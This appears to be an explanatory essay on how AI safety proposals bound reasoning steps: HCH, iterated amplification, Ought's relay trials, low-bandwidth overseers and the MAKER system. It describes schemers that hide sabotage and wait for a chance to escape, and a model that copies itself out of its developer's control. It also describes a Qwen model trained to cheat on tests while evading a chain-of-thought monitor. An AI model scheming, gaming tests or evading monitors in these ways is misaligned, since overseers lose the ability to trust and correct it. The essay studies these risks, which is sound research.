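# What makes a model's reasoning step comparable to a human's in size and kind

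## What a reasoning step is and why its size matters for alien objectives

In AI safety research, a reasoning step is a unit of thinking that a system's designer deliberately keeps small. In several proposals for building powerful AI, the designer chains together many of these steps instead of training one large system to get good results by whatever means work. Each step is small enough for a person to do and is done roughly as a person would do it. Researchers disagree about what should count as one step, but they share a worry about the objectives that a large, opaque system may pick up in training.

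The usual name for that worry is inner misalignment, meaning that a trained model pursues an objective other than the one its developers trained it for. Developers choose a measure of success, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model scores well. Models with very different inner workings can earn the same score. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), wrote about "mesa-optimizers", learned models that search for ways to reach some goal. The inner alignment problem is that this goal may differ from the intended one. They called their work speculative. *Institutional AI* (2026) restates the case for expecting such models, which is that training favours compact algorithms, and a search procedure can be very compact while producing behaviour of any complexity.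 An alien objective, in this sense, is one that nobody chose and that good behaviour during training does not reveal.

Small steps seem like a remedy because they leave little room for an alien objective. *The spectrum* (2022), from Ought, a research organisation that experimented with breaking up difficult questions, gives the example of someone who wants to know whether iron supplements will help. They could train a system to give whatever answers people rate highly, or they could spell out a procedure: make the question precise, search for candidate papers, check whether each is a randomised trial with a tolerable risk of bias, drop those that fail, and summarise the rest. Each step then has a job that people understand and can demonstrate. Ought thought that inner misalignment was most likely in models able to hide extensive knowledge, on the scale of new branches of science that people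 cannot follow, and that limits on computation and memory would lower the risk.

The hope rests on four premises:

1. Pursuing a hidden objective takes a good deal of connected thinking.
2. A bounded step cannot hold that much thinking.
3. People, or machines they trust, can read whatever passes from one step to the next.
4. The assembled system does not recreate what the designer denied to each step.

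If all four hold, a model with an alien objective has no place to work out how to pursue it. Fabien Roger made most of this argument in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*. He sketched a system of language models that pass work to one another in plain English, under human oversight, and he thought it would be safe because every part would be "too dumb to plan something that involves hiding information from humans". He gave his underlying hypotheses about how AI will develop about a 20% chance of being true, assuming that AI able to automate all cognitive tasks arrives before 2030.

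### Forward passes, written steps and calls

Language models produce text in pieces called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. A transformer, the usual design for these models, produces one token, takes the whole text so far back in as input, and then produces the next (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, 2026). One run of the network, from input to next token, is a forward pass. A call is one request to the model and its full reply, and it may contain many thousands of forward passes. The context window is the text the model can take into account in one call. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) assesses Google's Gemma 4 models at a context length of 256,000 tokens, or roughly 190,000 words.

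Many models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A written reasoning step is a line or sentence of that text. Developers can train on these steps one at a time. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* describes giving a model feedback on each step of a mathematical solution, which produced better results than feedback on the final answer alone.

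A simple arithmetic problem shows that a forward pass, a written step and a call can each cover a different amount of work. A hall has 17 rows of 24 seats, and 139 people are sitting in it. How many seats are free? If the model must reply with only the number, and "269" is a single token, then one forward pass does both the multiplication and the subtraction, and the intermediate result, 408, never appears in the text. If the model may show its working, it writes that 17 × 24 = 408 and then that 408 − 139 = 269. That is still one call, but it contains two written steps and perhaps twenty forward passes, and the later passes take the written 408 as input. A program could also split the problem into three calls. The first asks for 17 × 24, the second asks only for 139 to be subtracted from that reply, with no mention of seats, and the third checks the result.

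Limiting one of these units does little to limit the others. The number of layers in a network caps the length of any chain of operations within a forward pass, but a call can string passes together for as long as the model keeps writing. Roger estimated that even if only one token in ten is useful, writing 4,000 tokens allows 400 times as many serial steps as reading 4,000. Capping the length of a reply restricts the call, but it leaves each forward pass as powerful as before, and a program can get around the cap by making another call. Requiring every written line to contain one modest inference doesn't help much either, because the line may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) note in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that chains of thought sometimes leave out what influenced a decision or justify it after the fact.

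Even the forward pass is a natural unit only for some designs. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a network that feeds its whole top-layer internal state back into the bottom layer along with each token, so computation that isn't written out as text can continue from one token to the next. Roger had expected such designs to be outcompeted by ordinary ones, but this one matched standard transformers trained on twice as much text, and it often wrote shorter reasoning.

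### How well the premises hold up

People disagree about how much thinking a hidden objective takes. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses "schemers", models that behave well in training in order to gain power later, and lists what they have to do. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour now serves its later goal. It has to keep checking whether it can escape human control yet, without falling into traps that people set. If it also sabotages its work in the meantime, it has to hide the sabotage. The people most concerned about schemers tend to expect all of this to be easy. Carlsmith found that plausible for the initial decision, less so for the checking, and least so for the sabotage. He compared the checking to judging when to start a coup in a surveillance state whose police constantly stage false opportunities.

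Carlsmith also made a rough estimate of how much computation deciding to scheme would take. If a network has 1,000 layers and performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps on each input, and the decision takes at least ten of those steps, it uses around 0.1% of the available computation. He wanted to know whether training would select against schemers for wasting effort, but the estimate also weakens the case for bounded steps, because a thought that small fits easily inside a single forward pass. The argument for small steps therefore has to rest on the checking and the covering up. Carlsmith also raised the possibility that some of the thinking may not need to happen at run time, since training could store the conclusion "do well in training" in the network.

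A model can also cause harm without an elaborate plot. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) thought it likely that many of the most severe risks, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, require long reasoning. They left open whether this is true of severe risks in general, and expected more exceptions as people entrust AI systems with high-stakes work.

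Roger offered numbers on whether a bounded step is too small for a plot. He expected models built before 2030 to have fewer than 2,000 layers, and he guessed that an effective plan to defeat humanity takes more than 2,000 serial steps. He acknowledged that this guess was intuitive. He also noted that a model far better than any person at hacking or manipulation might succeed with simple rules of thumb, which is a good reason to doubt the guess. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) treats the claim that a step is too small for a plot as something developers have yet to establish, and calls for methods of showing that models "cannot cause catastrophes through single forward passes alone".

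The case for readability is stronger, at least for ordinary transformers. In these, information flows upward through the layers, and only written tokens carry it back to the start. Korbak and colleagues argue that long serial reasoning must therefore pass through the chain of thought. Models that learned language from human text also tend to use words as people do. But a reader may still miss the part that matters. Anwar and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its chain of thought, and selected a version that often cheated and concealed it. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. After further training that rewarded the chain of thought for being informative about the output, the monitor caught 37.4%, a large improvement that still left most of the cheating undetected, and it falsely flagged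 3.9% of honest attempts.

The remaining premise is that the assembled system, which must be capable of long and difficult thought to be worth building, does not regain the capacity to think at length out of sight or towards a goal that nobody set. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), a guide to the proposals of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives an example in which every worker means well. One group turns the aim of raising YouTube's revenue into the subgoal of raising the number of views. Another group, which knows only the subgoal, achieves it by counting every view three times. The FAQ also lists as an open problem whether designers can break up every task they care about without in effect creating an "AGI built out of human transistors", a mind whose parts do not understand its thinking. Small steps make this problem worse, because workers who see less of the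 task are less likely to notice what the whole system is working towards.

### Size and kind

The size of a reasoning step is how much work it does, which can be measured by the time a human would need, the input read or the serial computation. Its kind is which representations and procedures it uses, compared with a person's. A step can be similar to a human's in size but not in kind, or the reverse.

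Zhu's FAQ contains an extreme case of thinking that is human in kind but not in size. It concludes, from a chain of assumptions about how people of different ability compare, that someone with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in two billion years of reflection. Every minute of that reflection would be recognisable human thought, but the whole would be useless for safety as a single step, since nobody could say what the thinker would believe or want by the end.

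William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* considers the reverse case, a worker who may look at only a tiny piece of a problem at once. To recognise a cat under this rule, a system reduces the claim that the animal has pointy ears to claims about the angle between two lines, and eventually to the value of a single pixel. Each step is trivial, but people do not recognise cats this way, and the procedure leaves out the unspoken knowledge they use when they see a whole picture. Limiting the size of a step restricts how much plotting fits into it, while similarity in kind to human reasoning helps people understand what they read between steps and predict what a step will do in a new situation.

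### How long a human step lasts

"About the size of a human step" is ambiguous because human thinking has no single natural unit. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence and cognitive science, wanted theories that cover the full range of human perception, thought and action (*Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, online 2011). He sorted that range by duration. *Psychological Fundamentals for HCI*, a DePaul University course page, gives a version in which neurons and their circuits work in less than 10 milliseconds, mental operations take 0.1 to 10 seconds, tasks take minutes to hours, and social behaviour unfolds over days to months. The page also puts one basic cycle of mental processing at about 70 milliseconds, and the pause in which a computer user prepares for the next action at 1.35 seconds.

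The choice of unit can reverse a conclusion. Roger supported his figure of 2,000 serial steps with a comparison to the brain. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, and a person needs minutes to find a complex deceptive plan, which makes more than 100,000 steps. If finding the plan takes two minutes, there is time for 120,000 neuron firings in a row, too many to fit into 2,000 layers. But the same two minutes is about 1,700 cycles of 70 milliseconds, or about 90 mental preparations, and either number would fit. A neuron firing is arguably the closest match to the work of a layer, but nobody has shown that the two are equivalent.

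A step's duration also affects its kind. Newell argued that cognition is less constrained over longer time spans, according to *Unified Theories of Cognition*, a Bowdoin College course note on his book. The slowness of neurons limits how a person could recognise an object in a fraction of a second, but barely limits how they could spend an afternoon on a plan. A designer who lengthens a step from seconds to hours therefore allows more work in it, with less assurance about how that work gets done.

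Researchers define a reasoning step in different ways. Some define it as whatever a helpful person could do in a fixed time, which Saunders put at between fifteen minutes and a day. HCH, the endless tree of copies of one person that Christiano described in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), fits this definition if each copy has a time limit. Others restrict what the worker may see to a small, fixed set of possible inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the length of the longest chain of computation between one readable token and the next, which they call opaque serial depth. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) makes this measure more specific. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the company Conjecture, starts from the kind of reasoning. It proposes machines that would, for instance, play chess well only because they reason about it as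 strong human players do.

These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same piece of work. A model that answers the question about the hall in one forward pass does only what a person could do within fifteen minutes. But it leaves no readable trace of the 408, and it may not have multiplied in a way a schoolteacher would recognise.

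## Steps defined by what a person could do in a fixed time

One way to bound a reasoning step is to limit how long a person would need for it. In these designs, a step is a whole call, in which one worker receives one question, thinks about it, may ask other workers questions, and sends back an answer.

The idealised version is HCH, which Paul Christiano first defined publicly in January 2016. He imagined a man called Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to consult. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano thought this was the most precise description he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", but said it had plenty of problems.

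He also described versions that someone could build. If P is a prediction algorithm, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. P only has to predict one person's reply, given sub-answers that P itself has supplied, rather than what the endless tree would say. Christiano expected this version to make worse predictions but thought it would be easier to implement. He hoped it could match the underlying algorithm's abilities and still reflect a prudent human's judgment, but he did not know whether it would. A more guarded human would make the system better reflect that person's interests but also make it less capable.

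### Where the time limit comes from

Christiano's definition puts no limit on how long Hugh may think. In an earlier text, Christiano had imagined spending a few days on each question himself. Later writers set very different limits. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders gave a range of 15 minutes to a day for a "high-bandwidth overseer", who may read as much of the input as the time allows. Others discussing HCH have used an hour.

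The ten-minute figure comes from "relay programming", a game that the programmer Buck Shlegeris proposed after reading Christiano's posts. A team solves a hard programming problem by email, and each player has ten minutes to make progress and write to the next. As an example, Shlegeris picked a problem that he was 75% confident he could solve in five hours, but on which he expected to achieve little in ten minutes. He thought that ten-second turns would make the game impossible and two-week turns would make it much easier. Ought kept the ten-minute limit when it ran the game, as Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. In the discussion of the results, one reader wrote about "10 minute humans" as a starting point for safe AI. But Shlegeris had chosen the number to make the game interesting, and he did not argue in his proposal that a person becomes dangerous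 after ten minutes.

### How a timed worker becomes a trained model

Nobody can staff an endless tree with real people, so Christiano proposed training a model to take their place. The training alternates between amplification and distillation.

In amplification, a human expert H works with several copies of the current model, X. As *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) sets it out, H receives a question and thinks of useful subquestions, the copies of X answer those, and H reads the subanswers and decides how to answer the original question. The combined system should do better than X alone, but it is slow and expensive. In distillation, developers train a new model to produce the combined system's answers directly. If Aₙ is the model after n rounds, then:

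Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way. A network suggested moves, a compute-heavy search through possible continuations improved on them, and the network was trained to predict the search's choices. AlphaGo Zero could also learn from who won, but iterated amplification has no such outside measure of a good answer. Its only standard is how the human combines the pieces. OpenAI described the procedure as a series of progressively larger tasks. At each stage, people break slightly larger tasks into pieces that the current model can manage, and the solutions become training data for a model that does those larger tasks without human help.

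The tree that such a model imitates grows quickly. Suppose that A₀ gives no useful answers and that H may consult two copies of the previous model in each round. Then A₁ imitates one person working alone, A₂ imitates a person with two assistants, and Aₙ imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. After ten rounds, a single call to the model imitates 1,023 people working 15 minutes each, or about 256 hours of labour. The 15-minute limit therefore applies to each person in the imagined tree, not to the whole call. A designer who wants every call to remain a 15-minute step has to stop after A₁ and run the full tree each time.

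### The case for measuring steps in human time

This definition is appealing largely because people already understand the unit. Anyone who has set an exam or managed an office has some idea of what a competent person can do in 15 minutes and how that person is likely to go wrong, but nobody has comparable experience with a billion operations in a neural network. Saunders expected workers who think like people to have common sense about what other people want, and to produce solutions that are easier to follow and have fewer weird surprises. He also thought developers could build some version of the system immediately, without first settling hard questions such as which theory of decision-making is right, because a sensible person can make good decisions without one.

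The safety argument is that a helpful person with very little time can do little harm. A worker who receives a line of algebra to check, doesn't know what it is for, and stops after 15 minutes would struggle to advance a secret plan even if they had one. Saunders required only that the worker be trying to help, which is a much weaker condition than having wisdom or a correct account of human values. Readers of *Solving Math Problems by Relay* discussed an even weaker condition, that each unit be cheap and honest. All the thinking inside an honest unit goes into answering the question, and every message between units is in plain English, so an operator can find out what a system of honest units is doing by reading the messages.

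Short steps also make it easier to gather training data. Another reader of the relay trial pointed out that developers can collect many samples of what a person does in ten minutes, but hardly any of what a person does in ten years.

The argument is weaker for a large tree than for a single worker. Saunders worried about inputs that turn a worker against the system, such as a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail. A corrupted worker can pass the same input on to others. Suppose, for illustration, that each worker independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being corrupted. A tree of 1,023 workers then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one corrupted worker, and a tree of a million is almost certain to contain one. Christiano preferred to address this by restricting what a worker may read, which is a different way to define a step.

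### A textbook problem in 15-minute pieces

Saunders asked whether people could solve a problem from a mathematics textbook if none of them understood the material and each had only 15 minutes with the book. The problem might be to find the average number of tosses of a fair coin needed to get two heads in a row. If the relevant chapter has 12 pages, and a beginner can read and summarise four of them in 15 minutes, seven workers could divide the job as follows.

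| Worker | Reads | Sends back |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The problem and the other workers' replies | The final answer |
| Three readers | Four pages of the chapter each | A summary of those pages |
| Method writer | The three summaries | A method: write one equation for each situation the process can be in |
| Modeller | The coordinator's wording of the problem, and the method | Two equations |
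| Solver | The two equations | The number 6 |

In the equations, x is the average number of tosses still to come when the last toss was not a head, and y is the average when it was. The equations are x = 1 + x/2 + y/2 and y = 1 + x/2, which give x = 6. The team has spent up to 105 minutes. One student reading at the same pace would need 45 minutes for the chapter and perhaps another 15 for the problem. No member of the team has read the whole chapter, only the coordinator has seen the problem in its original words, and the solver does not know that the numbers relate to coins.

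A designer who fears hidden plans will like that arrangement, but it also lets mistakes through. If the coordinator tells the modeller that the tossing stops when "two heads come up", and leaves out "in a row", the second equation becomes y = 1 + y/2 and the answer becomes 4. Everyone after the coordinator works correctly, and 4 looks reasonable. To catch the error, somebody who understands both the problem and the method has to compare the equations with the original wording. The readers also miss information on other pages. If a symbol on page 9 is defined on page 2, the reader of page 9 can only report that it is undefined. More workers could check for such gaps, each taking another 15 minutes.

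### Ought's trials with people

Ought tested, without any machine learning, how well people can work like this. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argues more generally for such trials, in which people play the parts that models would later take. Its reason is that difficulties on the human side may appear only in realistic questions that the models of the time could not handle.

The relay ran from September to November 2018. Players took turns on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, and each player had ten minutes. (John Wentworth, whose criticism appears below, remembered five but said he was unsure.) They shared a document for notes and an editor for code. The 103 volunteers worked for 48 hours in total and solved four of the 40 problems they started.

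These results are hard to interpret. The 48 hours amounted to 288 turns, an average of about 72 minutes per problem, and Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people, so many attempts ended in less time than a lone programmer might have used. Goldhaber and Evans concluded that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than solo work, but stressed that they had not made a rigorous comparison.

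The longest chain, with 41 players and nearly seven hours of work, failed at least partly because nobody found a bug in one line of code during their ten-minute turn. One player recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document that had no clear next step. The same player did best when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which fits into ten minutes and requires no knowledge of the larger problem. On a puzzle called Prize Strings, players quickly built on one another's work and got the right answer.

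The relay also differed from HCH in that the players worked in a line, and each could see the original problem and everything written so far. Mosaic, which Ought's *Factored Cognition* project page lists as a prototype for breaking questions down recursively, was closer to HCH because each user saw only one subtask in the tree.

A later experiment did restrict what each person saw. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge a claim about a film review without reading the review. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's reviews and wrote a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and another expert chose quotations to rebut it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if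 every step passed.

Ought analysed 2,722 judgments and 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, which had about four steps each, the method accepted 11 claims, ten of them true. It rejected the other 14 true claims, and its overall accuracy was 69%. Accuracy was 65% with shallower arguments that had no subclaims, and Ought could not tell whether the difference was real.

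These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. The best rule in effect passed a step if its most sceptical judge gave it at least a 23% chance. Two other rules were 59% and 55% accurate, while rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate. Judges of the same step often disagreed widely.

The mistakes came largely from missing context. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", so a judge who read only those quotations had good reason to believe it. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but the evidence for this was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and no 200-character quotation could correct the impression. Under one of the rules, the method accepted nine false claims. In eight of those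 cases, the judges overlooked the absence of a key piece of evidence, which is hard for people to notice when they see only a fragment.

The experiment limited context more than time, and experts who had read the whole review built every argument. It therefore shows that people can sometimes check a well-divided argument piece by piece, but not that workers who each see only a fragment could have divided it themselves.

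### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that they generally could not, and that Ought's relay result was predictable. He calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and says anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen employees knows that people are bad at dividing up intellectual work. He described this as a deliberately uncharitable rant and said his considered opinion was kinder, but the rant contains a serious argument. Finding a good way to divide a new problem is hard in itself. Assembly lines work because somebody has already found a way to divide the work. A safety scheme that relies on factoring has to divide every problem it meets and every subproblem, and a single one that people cannot divide without losing something crucial may ruin the result.

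One reader objected that large companies clearly achieve things that individuals cannot. Wentworth answered that a hundred people can outproduce one person just by working a hundred times as many hours. He wanted to know whether they can still do it when a time limit prevents anyone from taking on a large piece of the work. Someone who had served on many engineering teams made the same point from experience, saying that ten people designing a product constantly explain things to one another until their understandings overlap, and that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not do that.

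Wei Dai, whose comments had influenced Saunders, and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that companies are a poor guide. Employees have different interests, while copies of one worker share the same ones. Companies also have to limit how many people they pay to coordinate others, while copies are cheap. Shah added that developers could work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to teach each employee. He also noted that after 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each, the model approximates an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) members, which might use strategies that no human organisation could.

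Wentworth accepted the argument about a shared way of cooperating, and said its supporters should therefore make it central to their proposals and test it on people now. The other arguments did not persuade him. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who nearly all wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Bureaucracies also seem to get worse as they grow.

Most of this dispute is about competence. A tree that cannot divide problems well will fail to be useful before it becomes dangerous, although developers who find it useless will be tempted to lengthen the steps or train their systems some other way. One of Wentworth's arguments is directly about safety. A worker deep in the tree might ignore the question and reply, with a compelling argument, that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Other workers may pass the message upwards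 because it is compelling, whether or not it is true. In a huge tree with many such messages, those that reach the top have been repeatedly selected for persuasiveness, even if every worker meant well. A short time limit probably makes this worse, because each worker has less time to check a striking claim.

Ought's trials are inconclusive. Some defenders of amplification never expected a small team to solve hard textbook exercises, and were counting on much larger trees and on machine learning to help divide the problems. That is a fair reason not to read too much into four solved problems out of 40. It also means that the proposal depends on trees far larger than any in these trials.

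### Whose ten minutes

The number of ten-minute steps in a task also depends on who is working. Before the relay began, Shah predicted that the puzzle Shlegeris had used as his example would take the relay at least 50 times as long as a lone programmer, which came to 250 hours or 1,500 turns. He made an exception for the case where one of the players happened to be an expert who could solve it in under ten minutes, and so in a single turn.

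Shah gave another example when someone asked at what point amplification produces a "human-level" system. He imagined a system that returns his own answer after a day's thought, with each round of amplification doubling his thinking time. He compared this with a day's thought by Issa, another participant in these discussions. Shah's day beats Issa's on questions about the culture of Berkeley but falls short on questions about the culture of Wikipedia, because the two know different things and probably have different talents. Shah thought he could catch up eventually but didn't know how long it would take, and suggested a hopeful upper bound of about as long as Issa had been alive. Fourteen doublings would give him 45 years. A day of one person's work can therefore match less than a day of another's on one question and decades on a different one.

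Extra time may not make up for every difference in ability. Another participant said it would be surprising if a tree of copies of someone with median mathematical talent, each with an hour to think, produced a valid proof of Fermat's last theorem. This is in tension with the claim in Zhu's FAQ that a moderately able person could prove it with enough reflection. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also warns that people may vary widely in how well they answer questions, and that some questions need more computation than a person can do in a short time. It adds that direct answers will probably come mainly from quick, intuitive judgment, although designers would like slow deliberation to play a part.

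In practice, the reference person might not exist. One reader of the relay trial argued that no individual could supply enough training data, so the model would have to learn from many people and imitate a blend of them. The blend could know things that no single contributor knows, and it is unclear whose values it would have. Another reader thought that most people would probably destroy themselves by accident if they suddenly had great power, and took little comfort from a model of "a human" in general.

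### The imitator behind the time limit

A time limit restricts how long the worker may think, but does little to restrict what the worker knows at the start. In the coin problem, four of the seven people only extracted a method from the chapter. A model that has already learned the method doesn't need them, and could do the whole job in one call while doing no more than a well-prepared student could in 15 minutes.

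The 15-minute limit is ambiguous because a model may work much faster than a person. If the limit means the model's running time, a fast model can fit far more into a step than a person could. If it means human working time, someone has to estimate how long a person would have taken to do the model's work.

The definition also doesn't specify how the model arrives at its answers. Distillation rewards a model for matching Hugh's answers, whatever thinking produces them, and the model may need abilities Hugh lacks to match him reliably. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) called making the distillation step safe the hardest challenge of the approach, and Shah also considers distillation the hard part. A reader of Saunders's post compared the problem to evolution, which selected for leaving descendants and produced humans, who want many other things. If distillation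 went wrong in a similar way, shorter turns would not isolate the fault, because the same trained network answers every call and any objective it had picked up would be present in every worker.

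## Steps defined by limits on input, memory and tools

Fifteen minutes is long enough to read an argument that changes someone's mind, so some designs limit what a worker may see, regardless of how much time the worker has. The unit is still a whole call, but the designer controls the question, the replies from other workers and anything a tool returns.

The reason for limiting input is the risk that some inputs will corrupt a worker. Christiano calls these inputs "attacks". In *universality and security amplification*, he contrasted them with chance failures, such as a copy of himself feeling an urge to destroy the world on one day in a million. He expected a large group to cope with chance failures, since they would rarely affect more than one member at a time. Extra copies don't help against an attack, because an argument that corrupts one copy will corrupt every other copy that reads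 it.

His solution was to break every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. Saunders calls a worker who handles such pieces a low-bandwidth overseer. The worker may look only at inputs from a small, fixed set, but can forward other material to further copies without looking at it.

Christiano needed some measure of how simple a question is. He defined the complexity of a question Q as

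k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

where µ(Q) is the probability that he would produce Q if someone asked him to pick a question at random. Half the time, he supposed, he would pick one by thinking of a larger question and taking a subquestion that comes up in answering it. A subquestion is then simpler than its parent as long as many different parents could have led to it. "When did this happen?" could come from asking whether an event caused the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If each question has 16 subquestions, each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent. The hope is that repeated splitting reaches questions simpler than the simplest attack. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition and expected a better one to replace it.

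### How small the inputs are

Christiano felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ questions would not contain an attack and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of 10³⁰, but he did not know where in between attacks would start to appear. People could run a test equivalent to roughly 10⁸ random trials, but not 10³⁰. He estimated that ten people, each inventing a question every 30 seconds during working hours, would produce two million a year, and that a little deliberate searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. At those rates, the team could do the equivalent of 10⁸ random trials in three weeks to five years.

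An item from either set carries little information. Picking one from 10⁸ takes about 27 bits, and picking one from 10³⁰ takes about 100. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that is enough to specify a phrase of two words in the first case and about seven in the second. Ordinary English is more predictable than random words, so Saunders's post puts the same range at 10 to 38 words of typical text. In a greyscale image with 16 shades, it is 6 to 24 pixels.

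A context window of 256,000 tokens can hold about 4.4 million bits at 17 bits a token, which is about 44,000 times the size that Christiano already considered unsafe. A window filled with ordinary English still holds about 500,000 bits, at the rate implied by Saunders's conversion. A single call to a current model is therefore far from a low-bandwidth step unless a program outside the model cuts down its input.

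Saunders pointed out that with so few possible inputs, a designer could record what the person does with each one and replace the person with a lookup table. At 30 seconds an entry, a table for 10⁸ inputs would take about 830,000 hours, or roughly 400 working years. That is a lot of work but possible, which is the main attraction of this definition. A table cannot have an objective of its own, and people can check every entry before the system runs. The guarantee weakens once developers train a network to imitate a large tree of such workers, because they cannot inspect the network entry by entry.

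The table also has to be useful. Christiano asked whether enough copies of an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common questions, could together become arbitrarily smart. If so, the table would be a compact core for reasoning. He thought that, if amplification works well, this core was about equally likely to be one that people explicitly understand or a messy one learned from humans. Saunders said that anyone who doubts that copies of a lookup table can do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth workers can do it.

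### What slicing leaves out

Wei Dai objected that people cannot use much of their knowledge when a task is divided this finely. A translator has learned from many examples how English phrases become French ones, and may be able to use that knowledge only by reading a sentence and translating it. Someone who sees two words at a time can ask whether they form an idiom, but cannot use most of a good translator's skill.

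Christiano accepted the example but proposed to keep slicing anyway. Translations would get worse, and after enough rounds the workers might know no French and could only recommend a dictionary. He thought this might be acceptable if the system learned to use outside sources well, including human translators. The designer would then have to weigh the benefit of each source against the risk of using it.

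He also had some evidence that splitting perception into small steps need not make it fail. The method of recognising a cat through ever simpler claims, down to a single pixel, came from a debating game he had played for three rounds. He believed the honest debater could win quite easily, but three informal rounds are weak evidence.

Saunders concluded that people have to work out explicitly how to reason, including about hard philosophical questions, and that a system built this way learns the explicit method rather than learning to reason from humans. This loses much of the common sense that made a person with fifteen minutes attractive as a unit. Christiano's limit makes a step very small, but the step may be human only in that a person filled in the table.

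### Limits in systems that developers have built

Developers have since built systems that restrict what each call receives, though seldom for Christiano's reason. An early one, described in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), did have a safety purpose, which was to produce written reasoning that people could rely on when checking a model. The model, an Anthropic system of the time, split a question into subquestions, answered each in a separate call that did not include the original question, and then combined the answers. If the question is whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members, for example, one call can count LostAlone's members without receiving the question about both bands.

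When the model answered subquestions in separate calls that hid the original question, it was 81.8% accurate on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, compared with 86.0% for an ordinary chain of thought. It was also harder to mislead. A biasing cue, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, lowered accuracy by 3.6 points with separate calls and 11.3 points with an ordinary chain of thought. A third method, which used subquestions within a single call, lost 16.0 points, so the protection seems to come from hiding the original question rather than from using subquestions. However, the calls that split the question and combined the answers still included the whole question. The model also relied more on its written reasoning with separate calls, where inserted mistakes changed the final answer 33.6% of the time, compared with 9.6% for an ordinary chain of thought.

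*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) divides a task into much smaller steps. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. The paper's system, MAKER, made a separate model call for each move. The prompt gave GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, a fixed strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model had no tools and replied with the next move and the new position.

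The changing part of that input is a little above Christiano's safe figure and far below his unsafe one. Twenty disks on three pegs can form 3²⁰ positions, about 3.5 billion, which take 32 bits to represent, and the previous move adds a few more bits. The correct solution passes through only about a million positions, so a lookup table could have supplied the moves.

The purpose of the limit was reliability. If a model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, it has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. MAKER therefore asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of any other. If p is the chance that one reply is right, s is the number of moves, and errors are independent, the chance of a perfect solution is at least

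(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, this comes to about 99.9%. MAKER used k = 3 and solved the puzzle without a mistake. It also threw away badly formatted replies and any that reached 750 tokens, because long replies were usually a sign of confused reasoning.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that the same design would make AI safer, since each call has a narrow view of the world and people can audit it separately. Voting works on mistakes that differ from one reply to the next, and in a trial on 10,000 positions, no position produced an error in both of two runs. But an objective that every copy of the model shares would pass the vote, just as ten copies of Christiano would all fall for the same argument. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, so the calls only had to carry it out. They did not intend the steps to be human in kind, and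 they recommend giving models tiny "micro-roles" that exploit their machine-like nature.

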